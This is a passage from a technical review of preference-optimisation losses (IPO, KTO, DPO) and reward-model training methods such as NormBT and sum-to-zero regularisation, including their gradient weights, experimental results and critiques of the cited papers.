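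"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" traces the problem to how much each method values a gain in preference probability. Its general objective maximises the average of Ψ(q), where q is the rate at which annotators prefer the model's response to an alternative, minus a penalty of strength τ for moving away from the reference model. When preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO correspond to setting Ψ(q) to the log-odds of q. On that scale, an improvement from 50% to 60% is worth as much as one from 99% to 99.33%.

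Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets Ψ(q) = q, so the first improvement is worth 30 times as much as the second. For a recorded pair, the resulting loss is

L = (h − 1/(2τ))²

where h is the expression in square brackets in DPO's gap, and τ plays the role of β. The gradient pushes the gap wider with a weight proportional to 1/(2τ) − h. On the scale of implicit rewards, where Δ = τh, this is proportional to

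½ − Δ

The weight falls linearly as the gap grows, reaching zero at a gap of ½. Past that point the weight is negative, so training narrows the gap. The strength τ doesn't change this target, but it determines how much the probabilities must change to reach it.

IPO also settles disputes differently. Suppose a share q of annotators prefers A to B. The average loss is q(h − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − q)(h + 1/(2τ))², which is lowest at

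Δ = q − ½

At 75% agreement, the gap is 0.25, compared with 1.10 under DPO. At 90% agreement, it is 0.40 instead of 2.20, and for unanimous labels it is 0.50 instead of infinity.

If the reference model gives two responses, A and B, a probability of 50% each and A always wins, IPO's best policy chooses A 51% of the time at τ = 10, 62% at τ = 1 and 99% at τ = 0.1. DPO's best policy chooses A every time at all three strengths.

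Azar and colleagues confirmed this behaviour on small problems with a few options and no text. With three options and each pair compared once, DPO learned to always choose the winner at every value of the regularisation strength τ, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when τ was large.

A second example, with four options A to D, is less convincing. D beats each of the others 75% of the time, while A beats B 99% of the time but usually loses to C and D. At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured D and DPO favoured A, which Azar and colleagues attribute to A's 99% win rate over B. But when all pairs are compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by the sum of their win rates, which is 2.25 for D and 1.49 for A. DPO's best policy should therefore also favour D, so the reported difference may come from details of sampling or training.

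They left tests on language models to later work. *Aligning Visual Contrastive Learning Models via Preference Optimization* (Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues, 2024), an early application, used DPO, IPO and KTO to train CLIP. CLIP matches images with text and can mistake a dog for a cat if someone writes "cat" on the picture. The chosen label names the real object, and the rejected label is the written word.

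Afzali and colleagues also point out that the DPO and IPO losses both depend only on log x₁ − log x₀, where x₁ is the chosen response's probability divided by its reference probability, and x₀ is the same ratio for the rejected response. Each loss is therefore x₀/x₁ times as steep in x₁ as in x₀. If the chosen response has doubled in probability and the rejected one has halved, x₀/x₁ is a quarter. They conclude that training lowers the rejected response faster than it raises the chosen one. The DPO and IPO weights don't prevent this, because each multiplies both parts of the gradient equally.

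### KTO and responses judged one at a time

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains on single responses, each marked good or bad, as with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The method is based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, and each additional gain or loss matters less the farther the outcome already is from that point.

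KTO measures each response by

u = β [ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − z₀ ]

where z₀ is the reference point, an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by matching prompts in a batch with responses to other prompts and averaging the log ratios, with negative averages set to zero. If training raises probabilities indiscriminately, z₀ rises as well and the good responses gain nothing.

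With equal emphasis on good and bad responses, the loss is 1 − σ(u) for a good response and σ(u) for a bad one. Training treats z₀ as a constant, so the gradient pushes a good response up and a bad one down with a weight of

σ(u)(1 − σ(u))

KTO's weight is largest at the reference point and shrinks on either side of it. DPO's weight stays large for badly misranked pairs because its loss, −log σ(Δ), contains a logarithm. Differentiating the logarithm divides the slope by σ(Δ), which cancels the factor that would otherwise make the slope small for these pairs. KTO's loss has no logarithm, so the factor remains.

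The table lists the three weights. For DPO and IPO, the value in the first column is the implicit reward gap of a pair. For KTO, it is u, which describes a single response. The table omits constant factors, so weights can be compared only within a column.

| Value | DPO | IPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 | 2.5 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.119 | −1.5 | 0.105 |

The methods differ more on records where the model's ranking strongly contradicts the label. At −5, DPO's weight is about twice its starting value, IPO's is 11 times its starting value, and KTO's for a good response is less than 3% of its maximum. If the label is wrong, it has almost no effect under KTO, but under IPO its weight grows the more the rest of the data contradicts it. However, IPO's small target gap should make such extreme values rarer.

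Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO's rule can also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. They suggest a lower β and longer training to reduce this underfitting.

When annotators disagree, KTO follows the majority, whereas DPO and IPO settle at a gap that reflects the size of the majority. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer A to B, and a developer marks the winner of each comparison as good and the loser as bad. With KTO's reference point held fixed, every update raises A relative to B, and the conflicting records do not balance at any gap. A 55% majority pushes in the same direction as a 95% majority, only more weakly. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that always siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

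### KTO compared with DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into single good and bad responses and trained seven Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the example responses for supervised fine-tuning, the usual earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate good answers. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO and DPO performed about equally well. Without it, KTO did better on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but there was no significant difference on the Pythia models. DPO without supervised fine-tuning also produced much longer answers.

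Human judges found a larger difference between KTO and DPO than GPT-4 did. On 214 prompts, they preferred the answers of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with KTO to the reference answers 72.9% of the time, and those of one trained with DPO 62.1% of the time. The 90% confidence intervals were plus or minus 5 to 6 percentage points. GPT-4's figures were 65.2% for KTO and 60.0% for DPO.

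KTO doesn't need matched pairs. When Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one response per prompt from the OpenAssistant dataset, which removed 72% of the training data, KTO still had a higher win rate than DPO (63.1% against 60.0%). In another test, they discarded up to 90% of the good responses and raised the weight on the rest to compensate. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way with KTO still did at least as well as one trained with DPO.

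These comparisons change both the format of the data and the shape of the weight. An ablation on UltraFeedback separates their effects. All models started from the same fine-tuned Mistral model and trained for one pass over the data. The table gives scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and AlpacaEval 2, and the average over six benchmarks.

| Training objective | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of six |
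|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 | 39.9 |
| KTO with a logarithm | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 | 36.4 |
| KTO with a constant weight | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 | 29.7 |
| KTO with the reference point at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 | 38.1 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 | 36.1 |

The version with a logarithm still learns from single responses, but like DPO, it gives the most weight to the examples the model scores most wrongly. Its results are close to DPO's on all three benchmarks shown. This suggests that most of KTO's advantage here came from how it weights examples, and little from splitting up the pairs.

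The constant-weight version tests Rafailov and colleagues' claim with better measurements than their sample outputs provide. The model's score on BIG-Bench Hard collapsed, but it beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2, so it was clearly still writing meaningful answers. Removing the weight seriously damaged some abilities without causing a general breakdown.

This is useful but inconclusive evidence about generalisation, because the benchmarks differ considerably from the training data. On TyDi QA, a test of question answering in several languages, KTO scored 31.2, against 36.5 for DPO and 36.3 for the starting model. BIG-Bench Hard scores are also very sensitive to settings unrelated to the shape of the weight. Halving the emphasis on good responses lowered KTO's score there from 52.6 to 30.5. The ablation doesn't show whether the other versions would have caught up if their settings had been tuned.

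### Does the best loss depend on the setting?

Ethayarajh and colleagues place DPO, KTO and PPO in a family they call human-aware losses. Such a loss subtracts a reference point from a response's log ratio and passes the difference through a non-decreasing value function. In DPO, the reference point is the implicit reward of the rejected response, and the value function is log σ.

In Ethayarajh and colleagues' first experiments, members of the family did at least as well as two methods outside it at every model size, although the differences were significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. One member, a simplified PPO trained on fixed data with a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one, matched DPO on every model except the largest. They infer that a loss with the right inductive bias may not need preference data. The comparison can't show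 that the family's defining features caused the result, because it included only two methods on each side and these differ in many other ways.

In the KTO paper, Ethayarajh et al. argue that the best loss depends on which inductive biases suit the setting. If preferences are consistent and contain few errors, they expect DPO to do better, because KTO may ignore hard but correct examples. If labels are noisy or contradictory, they expect KTO's tendency to ignore hard examples to be an advantage. For a task such as preventing toxic output, they suggest giving bad responses more weight than good ones, the reverse of what worked best on most of their benchmarks.

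This is a reasonable reading of the mathematics, but the experiments barely test it. KTO matched or beat DPO in nearly every comparison, which Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute to noise in public preference data. A direct test would vary the amount of noise and find where DPO overtakes KTO. The results across settings give the reading some support, since no single setting was best for every task. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raised KTO's score on a coding benchmark from 30.9 to 33.2 but reduced its score on BIG-Bench Hard from 52.6 to 49.8.

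In *Humanline*, a follow-up from an overlapping team, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) found large gains from two changes that apply to any of these losses. They asked why training on fresh samples from the current model usually works better than training on a fixed dataset. They argue that people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes, and that training should draw on data in proportion to these distorted perceptions. Their first change is to replace the reference model every few steps with the language model from one step earlier. Their second is to limit the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token to between 0.22 and 4.48. Tokens whose ratio falls outside this range contribute nothing to the gradient.

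They tested DPO, KTO and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method related to PPO, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On AlpacaEval 2, training on fresh samples gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on fixed data. With the two changes, each loss did about as well on the fixed data as it had on fresh samples. Most of the gain came from updating the reference model, but closing the gap completely also required the limits on the ratios. Data quality still mattered, since training on the quarter of responses to which the initial model assigned the lowest probability gave clearly worse results.

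Updating the reference model also changes DPO's error weight. If the reference is only one step old, the implicit gaps stay close to zero and every pair has a weight of about 0.5. Training then barely distinguishes well-ranked pairs from badly ranked ones, and the push on a pair doesn't fade as its total gap grows. DPO improved anyway, which is hard to explain if its success depends on concentrating on misranked pairs. The lack of fading may contribute to the instability that Liu and colleagues observed with frequent updates. In their mathematics experiments with GRPO, updating the reference at every step made training collapse, while updating it every 12 to 24 steps worked.

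The results don't confirm the psychological explanation. Liu and colleagues assume that people misjudge a language model's outputs the way they misjudge gambles for money, and they acknowledge that nothing guarantees this. The same changes also helped with mathematics problems, where a program checks the answer and human perception seems irrelevant.

### Do misranked pairs deserve the most weight?

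Two studies cast doubt on DPO's rule more directly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that DPO seldom corrects the pairs that a model misranks, even though it gives them more weight. *FocalPO* (2025) gave misranked pairs less weight than DPO does and reported better results.

The first finding is less paradoxical once we separate two meanings of "misranked". A model can give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, or it can have a negative implicit reward gap, which means it favours the rejected response more than its reference does. The error weight depends on the gap, which can be positive even when the rejected response is more probable. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*.

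If the reference model gives the chosen response a lower log-probability than the rejected one, training has to close that gap before the two are equally likely. The error weight shrinks as the gap closes. The table shows how much of the error weight remains when the two responses become equally likely, with β = 0.1.

| Reference log-probability, chosen minus rejected | Implicit reward gap when the two are equally likely | Error weight at that point |
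|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.5 | 0.378 |
| −20 | 2 | 0.119 |
| −50 | 5 | 0.007 |

All three pairs start with a weight of 0.5. The pair that the reference model misranks most badly loses nearly all its influence before the chosen response becomes the more likely one. When the reference is badly wrong, the gradient isn't small at the start of training, contrary to Yang and colleagues' claim that it is always small in such cases. It becomes small later, as the loss falls while the order remains wrong.

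They also describe the problem as a negative margin. If δ is the language model's log-probability for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one, and δ_ref is the same difference for the reference model, DPO's loss is

−log σ(βδ − βδ_ref)

This has the form of Llama 2's margin loss with a margin of βδ_ref. Unlike Llama 2's margins, which were never negative, this margin is negative whenever the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, so the loss can be low while δ is still below zero.

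When annotators disagree, DPO can leave a pair in the wrong order however long it trains. With 75% agreement and β = 0.1, DPO's gap settles at 1.10, which moves the log-probability difference by 11. A pair that starts at −5 ends at 6, in the right order, but one that starts at −20 stops at −9. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove this in general, and they cite as an advantage of KTO that its updates keep raising the probability of the majority's choice. IPO limits the movement more than DPO does. At τ = 0.1 its target is a movement of 5 even when labels are unanimous, so it would leave both the −20 and the −50 pair in the wrong order.

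Yang and colleagues' conclusion that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives when the reference model is this far off seems too strong. Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same ideal solution whenever the Bradley-Terry loss has a minimum at finite rewards, whatever the reference model prefers. RLHF's ideal solution also leaves the −20 pair at −9, as Yang and colleagues accept, because the penalty for moving away from the reference model outweighs the reward. They propose adding to the RLHF objective a constraint that favours the chosen response outright, and report that the resulting method outperforms earlier ones on standard benchmarks.

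It is unclear whether a model should correct every such pair. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so longer responses tend to have lower values. If each token contributes −0.5 on average, a chosen response that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one has a log-probability 50 lower. Making the model give the longer response the higher total probability would require a large change and might not improve its answers. A low share of correctly ordered pairs is therefore weaker evidence of failure for a language model than for a reward model, whose score doesn't have this built-in dependence on length.

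The evidence for giving misranked pairs less weight includes FocalPO's results and the KTO ablation, where restoring DPO's rule lowered the average score by 3.5 points. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute KTO's advantage on UltraFeedback to noise and contradictions in its labels, but they didn't vary the noise. The Reliability-Weighted DPO experiments varied the noise by reversing labels, and the method also beat DPO on UltraFeedback when no labels were reversed.

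## How distance between responses changes the weight of a pair: NormBT

How strongly a pair changes a reward model depends on both the error weight and how differently the network represents the two responses. The distance between the representations therefore acts as an unintended weight on the pair's gradient. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Distance Distracts* that this makes reward models learn too little from pairs with similar representations, such as a correct program and a copy with one bug. They propose NormBT, a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that removes much of the effect.

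### Where distance enters the gradient

An explicit reward model turns the prompt and response into a hidden representation h, a long list of numbers, and its final linear layer computes the score r = w·h + b. The constant b cancels within a pair, so the reward gap is

Δ = w·(h₁ − h₀)

The derivative of the gap with respect to w is h₁ − h₀. Multiplying by the error weight gives the gradient of the loss at the final layer, and its length is

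‖∇L‖ = (1 − σ(Δ)) · d, where d = ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The second factor, d, is the straight-line distance between the representations of the two responses. If the model is equally wrong about two pairs, the pair whose representations are five times as far apart gets a gradient five times as large.

This is exact for the final layer. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues need a further assumption, that two responses with similar representations also react similarly when the network's parameters change. Formally, let J₁ and J₀ be the derivatives of the two representations with respect to those parameters. The assumption is that ‖J₁ − J₀‖ is at most C·d for some constant C, and it gives an upper bound for the whole network:

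‖∇L‖ ≤ (1 − σ(Δ)) · d · √(1 + C²‖w‖²)

The bound rules out a large gradient for a close pair but doesn't guarantee one for a distant pair. The assumption could also fail, for instance if the network computes similar representations for two texts in different ways. Measurements suggest that distance is still a good guide to gradient size. Xie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between d and the size of the full gradient of the reward gap for a Gemma model. For a Llama model, the correlation was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 later. Among pairs with nearly the same reward gap, the gradient of the loss also rose with distance.

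Distance also limits the error weight, because the gap can't exceed ‖w‖·d in either direction. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) had already derived the final-layer formula in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* and found that ‖w‖ stays close to 1 during training. With ‖w‖ = 1, a pair at distance 0.5 has a gap of −0.5 at worst, so its final-layer gradient is at most 0.622 × 0.5 = 0.31. A pair at distance 10 that the model already ranks correctly by 2 points has a gradient of 0.119 × 10 = 1.19.

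This matters because small differences in text can decide which answer is right. In one RewardBench item, two programs are supposed to find the largest prime factor of a number. The correct one checks whether the candidate factor is prime, while the faulty one checks whether the original number is. They differ by a single letter, but the faulty program returns 1 for every number the task allows. By contrast, a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request share almost no text. On RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the smallest average distance and the smallest average gradient, while chat and safety pairs were much further apart.

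### NormBT's pair weight

NormBT multiplies each pair's loss by

v = μ / d

where μ is a running mean of the distances in recent batches. After each batch, the new μ is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the batch's mean distance. A tiny constant added to d prevents division by zero. The final-layer gradient then has length μ(1 − σ(Δ)), which no longer depends on the pair's own distance.

The table shows four pairs with μ = 6.

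| Distance | Reward gap | Error weight | Gradient with plain loss | Pair weight | Gradient with NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.500 | 5.00 | 0.6 | 3.00 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.731 | 1.46 | 3.0 | 4.39 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.269 | 2.69 | 0.6 | 1.61 |

In the last two rows, the plain loss gives the larger gradient to the pair that the model already ranks correctly. NormBT reverses this.

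NormBT uses a running mean because the network's representations, and with them the typical distance, change during training. Training treats v as a constant when computing the gradient, because otherwise it could lower the loss just by moving two representations apart, which would shrink the pair's weight.

The distance between two responses is the same in either direction, so the weight v doesn't depend on which response won. A pair with conflicting labels, trained on its own, therefore ends up with the same reward gap as it would without v.

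Even when two pairs have gradients of equal size, the score gap changes more for the more distant pair. A small step along the final-layer gradient changes a pair's own gap in proportion to v(1 − σ(Δ))d². For the first two pairs in the table, the plain loss changes the distant pair's gap 25 times as much as the close pair's. With NormBT, the ratio is still 5. Removing the effect of distance completely would require dividing by the squared distance.

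### Results on reasoning and other tasks

Xie and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on two datasets of 80,000 pairs. The first was a random subset of Unified-Feedback, which combines several public datasets, and the second was a curated collection from Skywork with RewardBench overlaps removed. They searched widely for the best learning rate for the plain loss, so it was a fair baseline. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in per cent for three of the four combinations of model and dataset.

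| Base model and data | Loss | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | Plain | 95.3 | 40.4 | 78.0 | 75.4 | 72.3 |
| | NormBT | 95.8 | 39.8 | 78.0 | 80.7 | 73.6 |
| Gemma, Skywork | Plain | 81.3 | 73.4 | 82.4 | 77.5 | 78.6 |
| | NormBT | 83.8 | 73.5 | 82.5 | 80.7 | 80.1 |
| Llama, Skywork | Plain | 86.0 | 78.3 | 89.9 | 67.1 | 80.3 |
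| | NormBT | 83.8 | 78.7 | 88.8 | 74.6 | 81.5 |

NormBT raised reasoning accuracy by 3.3 to 7.6 points across all four combinations of model and dataset. In the three combinations shown, the average rose by only 1.2 to 1.5 points, because the other categories mostly changed little or got worse. The exception was a 2.5-point gain on chat for Gemma with the Skywork data. With Llama and the Skywork data, NormBT lost 2.2 points on chat and 1.1 on safety. For Llama on Unified-Feedback, the fourth combination, the paper reports an average of 75.24 for the plain loss, but the four category scores average 74.70. If NormBT's printed average is right, its gain is about half a point larger than the difference between the printed averages.

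The reasoning gain also appeared in a smaller test with 40,000 pairs and five random seeds per loss, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in one run. In that test, NormBT raised reasoning accuracy by 5.2 points (standard error 2.1) and average accuracy by 1.5 points (standard error 0.6). Reasoning accounted for nearly nine tenths of the average gain.

Among the RewardBench pairs that only one of the two models ranked correctly, NormBT's advantage was concentrated at small distances, as the theory predicts. At larger distances, it was somewhat ahead when trained on Unified-Feedback and about level when trained on the Skywork data. However, the reasoning category includes the mathematics pairs whose formatting reveals the correct answer, so a separate score for the code pairs would be better evidence that the model had learned to spot errors.

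The evaluation also covered RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 and PPE. Xie and colleagues describe the gains as consistent across their experiments and largest on tasks that require fine distinctions.

Xie and colleagues tested best-of-N selection on 1,000 held-out prompts, with up to about 400 responses to each. A larger reward model scored the selected responses, and it gave higher scores to those chosen by reward models trained with NormBT than to those chosen by models trained with the other losses. But the larger model was trained on all of Unified-Feedback, so the result shows agreement with a model trained on the same kind of data. Xie and colleagues did not use NormBT in reinforcement learning.

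### Margins, smoothing and other ways of rescaling

On the Unified-Feedback data, Xie and colleagues also tried a margin inside the sigmoid, a loss scaled by the margin, and label smoothing. They based the margins on the difference between the two responses' ratings. They then added NormBT's weight to each of the three methods. The table gives average RewardBench accuracy for the Gemma model.

| Loss | Without NormBT's weight | With NormBT's weight |
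|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Margin | 71.2 | 72.3 |
| Scaled by the margin | 72.5 | 73.4 |
| Label smoothing | 70.0 | 73.5 |

Without the new weight, only the scaled loss beat the plain one, and its 0.3-point lead is well within the variation between seeds. Xie and colleagues suspect that the ratings used for the margins were noisy. The weight improved all four losses, but none of the combinations did better than NormBT alone, so the extra information about preference strength didn't help once distance no longer dominated the gradient.

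A weight that favours distant pairs had the opposite effect on reasoning. Xie and colleagues adapted it from an active-learning rule for choosing which pairs people should label. Safety accuracy rose from 78.0 to 79.0, but reasoning accuracy fell from 75.4 to 72.9.

Gradient clipping, a much simpler change, achieved nearly half of NormBT's gain in reasoning accuracy, raising it to 78.0. It limits the length of the overall gradient to 5 at each step, which prevents unusually large steps but doesn't rebalance pairs within a batch. Some of the harm from distant pairs may therefore come from occasional oversized steps.

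The exact form of the weight mattered, and three variants averaged below the plain loss. Replacing straight-line distance with cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the vectors, gave an average of 71.9. Measuring the distance between representations averaged over all tokens gave 69.7. Dropping the running mean, which left a weight of 1/d, gave 67.8, with reasoning at 65.0.

Xie and colleagues attribute the last result to the drift in distances during training, but the model may instead have learned too slowly. If distances average 20, dividing by them makes the whole loss, and so its gradient, about 20 times smaller. The experiments used stochastic gradient descent, whose steps shrink along with the gradient. The smaller loss would probably matter less with AdamW, which HelpSteer2's developers used.

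### Whether the plain loss is wrong to favour distant pairs

When two responses differ greatly in some feature, people's choice between them gives more information about the value of that feature than a choice between two nearly identical responses would. For a linear model on fixed representations, the plain loss accounts for this correctly if the Bradley-Terry model holds. Xie and colleagues' description of the distance factor as a spurious learning signal is therefore too harsh for such a model.

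Suppose a reward model has a single feature, half the pairs are at distance 2 and half at distance 10, and people's preferences are close to even. A distant pair then contains 25 times as much information about the feature's coefficient as a close pair. NormBT would weight the close pairs by 3 and the distant pairs by 0.6, so it would need about 44% more pairs than the plain loss to estimate the coefficient as precisely.

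This example leaves out the conditions that could justify NormBT. A reward model has thousands of features, and those that separate a refusal from a harmful answer mostly differ from those that separate working code from faulty code. The model therefore learns little about the second group from distant pairs. Training usually makes only one pass through the data, so it may end after the model has learned the features with large differences but before it has learned those with small ones. The network can also learn to represent faulty and working code further apart, but only if such pairs produce a strong enough gradient. If this explanation is right, NormBT's advantage should shrink with longer training.

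A small distance can also mean that there is little to learn from a pair. The responses may be near-duplicates, in which case the label could be little better than random. At a distance of 0.1, a gap of 0 and μ = 6, the plain loss produces a final-layer gradient of 0.05. NormBT multiplies it by 60, which makes it as large as the gradient from any other pair with a gap of 0. The weight has no practical upper limit, so the effect on earlier layers could be even larger if the pair's full gradient is larger than its distance suggests.

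The distance between two responses doesn't show whether they differ by a decisive bug or a meaningless change of wording. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and address it through the data. They removed pairs with identical ratings and argue that most of the remaining close pairs are hard but meaningful, though they warn that noisier datasets may need careful handling. They didn't test NormBT with deliberately added near-duplicates or wrong labels, so it is unclear how much noise it can tolerate before it loses its advantage.

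### Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation

Hong and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the same gradient formula. Since ‖w‖ hardly changes, training can widen the reward gap only by moving the two responses' representations apart or by aligning their difference with w. In their experiments, the distance between chosen and rejected responses grew on average throughout training and varied increasingly from pair to pair. They attribute reward models' poor performance on unfamiliar data to this spread.

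Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, leaves each pair's weight alone and adds a penalty to the loss:

λ · (average score of all responses in the batch)²

Hong and colleagues say that this restrains extreme scores, and they give a gradient that pushes each response's score towards zero in proportion to its size. But that is the gradient of a penalty on the average of the squared scores. Their formula instead squares the average, which pushes every score in the batch by the same amount. Scores of 10, −10, 0.1 and −0.1 average zero, so the penalty is zero even though two of the scores are extreme. Either the code differs from the formula or the method works for some other reason, perhaps because it fixes the zero point that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves arbitrary.

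Hong and colleagues tested generalisation more directly than the NormBT experiments did. They trained on 51,200 UltraFeedback pairs, treated an existing reward model's preferences as the true ones, and tested separately on new prompts and on responses from language models that had not contributed to the training data. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the penalty barely changed accuracy on familiar material (84.9%, compared with 84.8% without it). On unfamiliar material, they measured how well the model's ranking of four responses matched the true ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1. The penalty raised this score from 0.679 to 0.702 for new prompts, from 0.620 to 0.640 for responses from new models, and from 0.609 to 0.631 when both were new. The gains were smaller for the smallest models, and below 0.002 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

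Two alternatives did worse than the plain loss in every test. One added a separate classification loss for each response, the same kind of loss that beat Bradley-Terry in Sun and colleagues' experiments with fixed embeddings. The other divided the reward gap by the combined size of the two scores, √(r₁² + r₀²). This ratio can't exceed √2, so the model can't predict any preference with a probability above about 80%. NormBT avoids this problem because it rescales the loss and leaves the predicted probability unchanged.

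A stronger penalty raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, where style favours the wrong answer, and lowered it on the Easy ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent for 8-billion-parameter Llama models trained on the Skywork data.

| Penalty strength λ | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.4 | 74.0 | 47.8 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 87.4 | 74.3 | 47.9 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 85.0 | 73.5 | 52.1 | 70.2 |
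| 0.01 | 81.9 | 72.5 | 55.7 | 70.0 |

The overall score hardly changes, so the penalty seems to reduce the model's reliance on style without improving its judgments in general. The first row comes from Skywork's published model, which may have been trained differently from the others. But the model with the weakest penalty scores almost the same as Skywork's, so the penalty probably caused the trend.

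Hong and colleagues also compared the reward models in reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with the Skywork model as its reward, and another with the reward model that used λ = 0.001. Their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were similar, at 8.4% and 9.0% respectively, but the average response length fell from 2,180 with the first reward model to 1,337 with the second. This difference is consistent with the weaker reliance on style in the RM-Bench results.

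## The same loss with two kinds of reward: explicit and implicit reward models

Most of the comparisons so far changed the loss, the weights or the data. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) kept all three fixed, along with the initial language model, and changed only how the reward model computes a score. On a chat dataset, this changed ranking accuracy on familiar data by more than 10 points, more than most of the changes of loss did.

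The explicit model computes its score with a linear layer, r = w·h, while the implicit model uses DPO's reward, r = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Engineers can train either with the Bradley-Terry loss. Some developers label new pairs with a language model trained by DPO instead of training a separate reward model.

### Early measurements of the gap

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 but left open how well it would generalise to unfamiliar data compared with learning from an explicit reward. They called for a more comprehensive study than their initial tests.

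Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the ranking accuracy of the two kinds of reward model in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or Arena data, then tested each on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets covering chat, question answering and summarisation. Neither kind was better on the dataset they were trained on, where the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate more than 90% of the time. The implicit model's accuracy there was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

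Two further tests separated the effect of new prompts from that of new responses. In the first, models trained on summaries of Reddit posts ranked summaries of news articles. In the second, models trained on UltraFeedback ranked responses that Llama 3 models had written to UltraFeedback prompts. The implicit models did worse than the explicit models in both. However, the explicit models made one pass through the data, while the implicit models made two passes at a fifth of the learning rate, so tuning may account for part of the gap.

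The gap also affected the language models trained with these labels. In iterative DPO, the current language model writes new responses, a reward model labels the better response in each pair, and DPO trains on the result. Lin and colleagues started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, whose length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 10.1% after ordinary DPO. After two more rounds, it reached 13.9% with labels from the explicit model and 11.1% with labels from the implicit one.

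### Does the implicit model fail because it has to write?

An implicit reward model raises a response's score by making the language model more likely to write that response. Lin and colleagues mention a conjecture from earlier work that the implicit model might do worse because it has the harder task, just as writing a correct proof is usually harder than checking one. Razin and colleagues say that *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* makes a related argument to explain why DPO usually produces worse language models than RLHF. They accept that the argument may hold for the trained language models but deny that it explains the difference in ranking accuracy.

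Their first theorem relies on the fact that the implicit reward measures a change in probability, not the probability itself. Suppose the reference model writes a correct answer with probability p, and we multiply the probability of every correct answer by e^(δ/β), then rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. Every correct answer now scores exactly δ higher than every incorrect one, but the total probability of a correct answer grows by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). If p is one in a million and δ equals β, the resulting model ranks every pair correctly but writes a correct answer fewer than three times in a million.

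To test whether training produces such a model, Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no one knows an efficient way to find one in every large graph. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 1,000 graphs with ten points each, where the chosen response was a valid route and the rejected response an invalid one. On 200 new graphs, the implicit model's ranking accuracy was 99.3% and the explicit model's was 98.0%. The language model underlying the implicit reward model also generated one route for each training and test graph, and none was valid.

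This experiment is better evidence than the theorem, because training usually widens reward gaps far beyond what a correct ranking needs. At the experiment's β of 0.01, a gap of 3 would allow the probability of a correct answer to grow by a factor of e^300, so the theorem doesn't show that a fully trained model couldn't write correct answers. The ranking task may also have been easy. A random ordering of the points would need about six connections that the graph doesn't have, so if the rejected routes were random, a rough count of missing connections would be enough to spot them. Even so, the implicit model learned to rank answers without learning to write correct ones.

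### How one training pair changes another response's score

Razin and colleagues looked for the cause by working out how one training step on a pair changes the score of a response outside that pair. They assumed that hidden representations stay fixed and only the final layer learns.

For an explicit model, let h₁ and h₀ be the representations of the chosen and rejected responses, h′ that of the other response, and η the learning rate. The step adds η(1 − σ(Δ))(h₁ − h₀) to w, so the other response's score changes by

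η(1 − σ(Δ)) · h′·(h₁ − h₀)

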